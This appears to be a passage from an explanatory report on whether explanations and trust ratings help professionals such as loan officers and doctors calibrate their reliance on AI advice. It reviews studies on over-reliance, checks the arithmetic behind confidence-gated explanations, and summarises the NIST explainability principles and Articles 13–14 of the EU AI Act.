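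Explanations may do the most harm to people who know the subject but doubt themselves. Students with above-average accuracy and below-average confidence gained 3.6 points from explanations of correct advice and lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong advice. The paper reports a net gain of 1.0 point for this group, but its formula gives a loss of 0.7. The statistical tests didn't establish that explanations of wrong advice harm skilled students more, so this needs a further experiment.

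### When withholding an explanation would pay

Khanna and colleagues recommend showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is high, a condition that some trust ratings also use. They consider a cut-off of 85%, which 45% of cases would pass, with 91% of the advice in those cases correct. They estimate that explaining only these cases would raise average accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 for explaining every case.

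That estimate is hard to reproduce. If explanations have the same effects at every level of confidence, the gain from the gate is

0.45 × (0.91 × 6.0 − 0.09 × 4.4) = 2.3 points,

which is less than the gain from explaining everything. The gate avoids some harm, but it also withholds many explanations that would have helped. On the same assumption, an explanation improves accuracy on average whenever the advice is more than 4.4 / (6.0 + 4.4), or 42%, likely to be correct. A cut-off as high as 85% would make sense only if the harm from wrong advice is much more costly than the benefit from correct advice is valuable, or if explanations mislead people more when confidence is low. The experiment does not settle either point.

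### Accurate explanations of wrong findings

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each of 80 images, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestion came with no explanation for 20 images, a saliency map for 20, a written explanation for 20 and both for 20. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were correct, and paid the best-performing fifth of participants double.

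Written explanations led to significant over-reliance. Adding a saliency map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the three types of explanation. The model chose a finding before writing its explanation and had learned to write from real radiology reports, so it could describe a wrong finding in the language of a competent radiologist.

Three experienced radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. These are ratings of source accuracy, and Kayser and colleagues explicitly distinguish them from faithfulness. They name four combinations:

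| | Explanation mostly accurate | Explanation mostly inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct finding | Convincing: people accept the finding | Confusing: people doubt a correct finding |
| Wrong finding | Misleading: people accept the error | Revealing: people notice the error |

A rating based on source accuracy would guide people correctly in the convincing and revealing cases. In the misleading ones, it would give a high score to an explanation that was already leading doctors towards the wrong finding. A loan officer would face the same problem if the tool correctly reported two missed payments by an applicant who would have repaid. The researchers picked explanations to cover the full range of accuracy, so the study doesn't show how common each combination is in ordinary use.

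### Data scientists who misread their own tools

People trained in machine learning may also trust explanations too much. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed 6 data scientists, observed 11 others at work and surveyed 197. Participants used two common tools: SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input factors, and a type of model that adds up a separate effect for each factor. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

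A lender would ask these people to check a vendor's faithfulness score. If they misread the chart behind the score, the officer can't rely on their approval of the badge. The 2025 study of sleep scorers gives no sign that professionals have since become more sceptical of explanations.

### What simulations leave out

There seems to be no published field study of a deployed tool that shows users both a confidence score and a faithfulness score. More broadly, *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* reported in 2022 that cues to help people calibrate their trust were not widespread in research or in market-ready systems.

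An hour-long experiment can't show what happens over months. The medical students saw 15 cases, and about a quarter of the advice was wrong. An officer whose tool is wrong once in 50 files might stop reading the explanations by the second week, or might learn which kinds of file need a check.

Time pressure can change how sure the officer needs to be before she skips a check. With the weights used earlier (5 for a wrong decision, 1 for a check), a long queue that doubles the weight of a check lowers her threshold from 80% to 60%. A badge with a fixed cut-off of 0.8 would then be too strict for her, and she might reasonably ignore it.

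Accountability can also change how much a professional loses from a wrong decision. Suppose the lender forgives a loan officer who followed the tool but blames one who overruled it. She might then lose 2 instead of 5 when she follows the tool and is wrong. It would be in her interest to rely on any answer more than 50% likely to be correct, although the lender still loses 5 for each wrong decision. But having to defend each rejection to the applicant could make her more careful. Experiments that offer small payments for correct answers can't reproduce either kind of pressure.

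A lender that already uses such a tool could measure these effects by hiding the badge on a random half of its files for several months. It would also need an independent review of a sample from each half to judge the rejections.

### What NIST and the EU ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on explanations. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues say a system should give reasons for its outputs in a form its users can understand. Under their third principle, explanation accuracy, an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process. This is close to faithfulness, and they distinguish it from decision accuracy. Under the fourth, knowledge limits, a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently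 confident in its output.

A tool could follow both principles without a trust rating. Its designers would have to test whether its explanations describe the model, and the tool would have to withhold or flag answers outside its limits. The guidance doesn't require designers to combine the results, and its distinction between the two kinds of accuracy is a reason not to.

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for "high-risk" systems, which include most tools that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and, where applicable, describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 13 doesn't require an explanation beside every output, although Khanna and colleagues present the Act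 as a mandate for universal explanations.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A badge that encourages officers to accept answers without checking them could undermine that requirement.

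Neither article requires a confidence score for each answer, a faithfulness score or a trust rating. Both were due to apply to credit tools from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment in force since July postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.
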